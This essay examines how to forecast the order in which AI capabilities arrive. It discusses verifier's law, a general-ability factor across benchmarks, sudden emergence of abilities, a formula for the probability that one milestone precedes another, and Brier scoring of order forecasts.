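In 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed what he calls "verifier's law": the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. According to Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, this depends on five conditions:

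1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
5. Solutions can be ranked from better to worse, instead of only passing or failing.

The reason is how developers train models. A language model first learns by imitating text, most of it written by people. In reinforcement learning, as Toner explains in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, the model instead tries to solve problems. If a computer can grade the attempts, developers can reward good ones an enormous number of times without paying people to do the grading.

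Checking is often much easier than solving. A completed Sudoku takes moments to verify, and anyone can see whether a website works, even if engineers spent years building it. But fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and finding out whether a new diet is healthy would take years. People can make a task easier to check by preparing an answer key or a thorough set of software tests, so a task's place in the order depends partly on how much effort people put into making it easy to check.

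The ten milestones support the rule. A computer can easily check the results of five of them: poker, Atari games, short Python programs, the Putnam exam and mathematical research, if the proofs are written in a language such as Lean. The rule puts these five before the other five, and it gets 23 of the 25 pairs right. Both mistakes involve the history essay, which AI could write before it matched the best Putnam entrants or did mathematical research. The rule doesn't order the tasks within either group.

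Folding laundry fails the conditions about speed and number because a robot needs time and a real shirt for every attempt. So it is not another exception, even though anybody can see whether a shirt is folded. Wei also gives speed of iteration as the reason progress has been faster in the digital world than in the physical one.

Persuasion is a more serious exception. Checking whether an argument worked means asking a person, and the answer is noisy. Yet AI was more persuasive than elite debaters within months of reaching gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad. Training models on measured changes of opinion added little, so most of the skill probably came from imitation and general improvement. The simulated vending machine business is an exception of the opposite kind, since a computer can calculate the profit but models still run the business badly. The rule can partly explain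 this, because a bad decision may take a long time to affect the score.

Wei's evidence is that most benchmarks are easy to verify and AI has solved most of them so far. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because researchers rarely adopt benchmarks that are hard to score, which leaves few hard-to-check ones for comparison. The law also covers only tasks that are "possible to solve", so its defenders can explain any failure by saying the task was impossible.

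In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The gap is clearly large, as the contrast between the Riemann proof and the Stockholm café suggests, but there is no common measure, as Wiblin pointed out, so it is hard to tell whether the gap is growing.

If training on checkable problems also improves other skills, open-ended abilities will follow the checkable ones after a delay. If it doesn't, the delay could keep growing. Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree about whether such training improves other skills, and that most of the evidence on reasoning techniques comes from mathematics and programming.

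### One general ability behind many skills

Perhaps AI systems have something like general intelligence, and each capability arrives when this general ability passes a certain threshold. In the simplest version, a system's score on a test has two parts:

score = weight × general ability + a part specific to that test

If the part specific to each capability were always zero, faster progress would make every capability arrive earlier, in the same order. Forecasters' only error would be about the pace of progress, and it would be shared across all capabilities.

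Several studies have estimated how much of the variation in test scores a single factor explains.

- Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, started with 421 model configurations (a model at a particular reasoning setting) and 12 benchmarks. Among the 96 configurations with all 12 scores, every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, and the main component explained 79% of the variation.
- *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks.
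- Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that the share rose to 92% for models from March 2023 to March 2024, then fell to 64% after reasoning models arrived.

The fall Krakauer reports is weak evidence that AI abilities are becoming less correlated, which would be important if true. It comes from four benchmarks, and the last group has only four models. With so few models, the main component has to explain at least a third of the variation even if the scores are unrelated. The larger and more recent studies still find one dominant factor.

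Part of that factor is that newer models are better at everything. When Zhu removed the effect of release date, the main factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks fell from 75% to 60%, though the size of the drop is very uncertain. This general improvement is useful to a forecaster because its pace moves all the dates together.

A single capability score still misses some differences between models. Zhu could predict 77% of the variation in benchmarks of paid or agentic work with one overall index and 81% with three factors, but this advantage disappeared with another type of prediction model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models on a single scale of capability, cites an analysis with a second component named "Claudiness". This component represents strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics, a pattern common in Claude models at the time.

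These correlations contain no thresholds, so they can't show which capability comes first. Prunty and colleagues' profiles come closer to showing this. All six systems had a similar pattern of strengths and weaknesses, and the differences between abilities were much larger than those between systems. Factual knowledge was the strongest ability in five of the six. Planning, reasoning about the use of objects, and object permanence were generally the weakest.

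A largely stable ranking suggests that the next system will probably have the same strengths and weaknesses as the last. But weak abilities can improve suddenly. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 on planning, while the next-best system scored 2.37. The sample is also narrow, with six text-based profiles from two companies, and Prunty and colleagues tested the models without the tools and external memory that agents often have.

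Claude Mythos Preview shows how uneven one model's advance, or at least the evidence for it, can be. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks, which mostly measure the ability to exploit known software flaws. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Twenty-one organizations reported 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April than their 2025 level, and 262% more in May. However, Anthropic was supplying up to $100 million of computing credits for the search, so older models might have found many of the same flaws with equal funding. The model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already searched.

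If only general ability mattered, the model should have been equally far ahead at both skills. Epoch AI's evidence doesn't rule this out, because no benchmark for finding flaws still had room for improvement. The evidence is also consistent with a jump in one skill and a smaller gain in another that was already strong.

The general-ability rule explains essays and persuasion better than verifiability does, since both improved as models improved generally. It does worst on physical work. The benchmark studies mostly leave out robots, and GPT-6.2 Astra's failures in the humanoid simulation suggest that a model can have high general ability and still be clumsy. A forecaster also needs the other rules, because applying this one still means guessing each capability's threshold.

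### Abilities that appear suddenly

All four rules work better if abilities develop gradually. Bengio and colleagues warn that a specific ability can appear unpredictably even while overall performance improves steadily. In their example, models improved sharply at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. Researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are and whether better methods will make them easier to forecast.

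Some jumps come from how researchers score answers, as Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023. Suppose a model has to get all ten digits of an answer right. If it gets each digit right 80% of the time, the whole answer is right only 11% of the time. At 90% per digit, that rises to 35%, and at 98%, to 82%. A researcher who scored each digit separately would have seen the improvement coming. But this doesn't explain a jump caused by a new way of prompting, because the old measurements contain no sign of it.

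Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to predict jumps during training. Howe began with 466 small runs that showed "grokking", in which a network first memorizes its examples and only much later learns to handle new ones. Some warning signals worked well until Howe changed the training conditions. The signal best at avoiding false alarms then stopped giving useful warnings.

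The main result comes from 118 other runs with small language models. Howe studied induction, the ability to notice that a sequence has appeared before and continue it in the same way. Before models acquire this ability, they form an internal mechanism that attends to the previous word or symbol. In 30 runs that differed only in their random starting point, the time at which this mechanism formed predicted almost perfectly which runs would acquire the ability sooner. It gave a median warning of 975 training steps, or about 15% of the run. A warning based on the model's overall training error ranked the runs equally well but came only 50 steps ahead.

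Howe then fixed the forecasting rules and tested them on 25 new runs in three unfamiliar settings. The ability arrived within the predicted interval in 24 of them. When Howe designed a language in which the early mechanism was useful for another reason, the mechanism gave a false alarm in all ten runs where induction could not develop. Combining it with a sign of the ability in the model's behavior removed the false alarms.

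So at least one sudden ability is predictable. But researchers already knew what precedes induction, and they don't know what precedes most dangerous abilities. Howe also used many small, repeated runs, while a leading laboratory may train its largest model only once. The method gives a warning during training, which could help a developer decide when to stop and test a model. A planner in 2026 can't use it to forecast whether persuasion or research skill will advance more by 2030.

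### The probability that A comes before B

Over years, a forecaster can treat a possible jump as extra uncertainty about one ability's date. Suppose A's forecast date is three years before B's. Each arrival date has three parts:

arrival of A = forecast for A + *S* + *D*₁

arrival of B = forecast for B + *S* + *D*₂

*S* is the error in the pace of the whole field, so it is the same for both. *D*₁ and *D*₂ are independent errors that affect only A or only B. All three follow a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation (typical size) of *s* for *S* and *d* for each *D*. Subtracting the first line from the second removes *S*:

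arrival of B − arrival of A = gap + *D*₂ − *D*₁

The difference between two independent errors of size *d* has a standard deviation of *d*√2. A comes first if the result is above zero, which has the probability

*P*(A before B) = Φ(gap / (*d*√2))

Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. It is 50% at 0, about 84% at 1 and about 98% at 2. The table uses a gap of three years and a shared uncertainty *s* of eight years.

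| *d*, years | Uncertainty of each date, √(*s*² + *d*²) | gap / (*d*√2) | Probability that A comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.1 years | 2.12 | 98% |
| 2 | 8.2 years | 1.06 | 86% |
| 6 | 10 years | 0.35 | 64% |

The dates are very uncertain in every row, but the order is nearly certain in the first row and doubtful in the last row. If *s* were 20 years instead of eight, the probabilities in the last column would not change.

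*d* is hard to estimate, but Japan's 1971 survey gives a rough figure for expert forecasts of technology in general. Among pairs of topics where only one had arrived by 1996, that topic was the one forecast to come first in about 86% of pairs with forecast dates ten years apart, and about 70% of pairs with dates five years apart. By the formula, both results imply a *d* of about six and a half years. The true value may be higher, because pairs in which only one topic has arrived tend to be those with arrivals far apart. With a *d* of six and a half years, a three-year gap between forecast dates gives only about a 63% chance that the order is right.

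A forecaster can use a smaller *d* for two closely measured abilities over a short period. On Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. *d* should be larger for distant forecasts, as the 2016 survey's large errors on the Putnam exam and mathematical research suggest.

The error cancels only if both dates share it. If A is a software ability, B needs a robot, and the pace of one field doesn't help predict the pace of the other, each date has its own eight-year uncertainty. With a *d* of two, the chance that A comes first then falls from 86% to about 60%. This is probably the most useful warning for anyone ordering a list that mixes software and robotics.

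The formula also assumes that both things will eventually happen. Suppose A has a 90% chance of ever arriving and B a 60% chance, independently of each other. Using the 86% from the second row, the chance that A comes first is

0.9 × 0.6 × 0.86 + 0.9 × 0.4 ≈ 0.82

The first term covers cases where both A and B arrive, and the second covers cases where only A does. B comes first about 14% of the time, and neither ever arrives in the remaining 4%.

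AI models could supply the dates, but they also have weaknesses as forecasters. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on scientific advances that came after their training data ended. GPT-5.4 picked the right technical approach from four options 79% of the time. But it did no better than chance at predicting whether an advance would happen, and the dates it predicted were nine and a half months too late on average.

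Both weak results have caveats. Many of the "no" questions were slightly altered versions of real findings, which made them unusually tricky. All the advances had appeared by March 2026, so the test left out anything that took longer than a model expected. If the models' predicted dates were all too late by about the same amount, their predicted order could still be good, but Wu and colleagues did not test this.

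### Scoring forecasts of order

The usual way to score a probability is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

score = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the stated probability that A comes first, and *o* is 1 if it does and 0 if B does. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 86% scores 0.02 if A comes first and 0.74 if B does, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. If the probabilities are accurate, forecasts of 86% average about 0.12 and forecasts of 64% about 0.23. A forecaster with many close pairs can therefore give accurate probabilities and still score only slightly better than someone who always says 50%.

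Easy pairs raise scores. Anyone can predict that AI will write a passable film script before it writes one that wins an Oscar, so scores mean little unless several forecasters answer the same questions. Pairs drawn from one list also overlap. Ten capabilities make 45 pairs, and each capability appears in nine of them, so misjudging one capability, such as doing laundry, can produce several wrong answers. Scorers should treat the results as evidence from ten items, not 45.

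If neither capability has arrived, the pair has no result yet. If such pairs are left out, early scores come mostly from pairs with an early arrival. It is better to set a deadline and ask for three probabilities: A first, B first, or neither by then. The score is the sum of the three squared errors. A forecaster who gives these outcomes 60%, 20% and 20% scores 0.24 if A comes first and 1.04 if neither arrives. Someone who gives each outcome a third scores 0.67 whatever happens.

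If A has not arrived by its forecast date, the whole field may be slow or A may have a problem of its own. When *s* is much larger than *d*, a slow field is the more likely explanation, and the forecast order should hardly change. When *d* is large, A's delay is a good reason to raise the probability that B comes first.

### Were the rules fitted after the fact?

Given enough ways to sort ten milestones, somebody will always find a rule that fits. Dividing them into checkable and uncheckable tasks has this weakness, because anyone doing so in 2026 knows which tasks AI has done. A skeptic could add that AI was already doing well at mathematics and programming when Wei proposed verifier's law.

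The objection is weaker for Moravec's paradox, which the researchers in the 2016 survey could have used but mostly did not. Wei's law also came before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs. Those are real successes, although in a field where the law's supporters already expected rapid progress.

Researchers can avoid the problem by fixing their rules before they see the results. Howe did this, and a signal that had seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning failed on new runs. Zhu set thresholds for four hypotheses in advance and reported that one failed outright and another failed partly. If either had chosen the tests afterward, those failures might have looked like successes.

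Forecasters could do the same for the order of capabilities by choosing pairs of tasks on which the rules disagree. For example, they could forecast whether AI will first fold laundry to a shop employee's standard or organize a wedding for 100 people. Folding laundry is much easier for people, but Moravec's paradox suggests the wedding will come first because it needs no robot. They could also compare matching a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* with writing an excellent text adventure. Verifiability suggests the card game will come first because a computer can score it, while general ability suggests no clear order unless the forecaster first states which task requires more of it. AI had done none of the four by Cotra's August review, so forecasters could still assign probabilities to the order within each pair before learning the answers.
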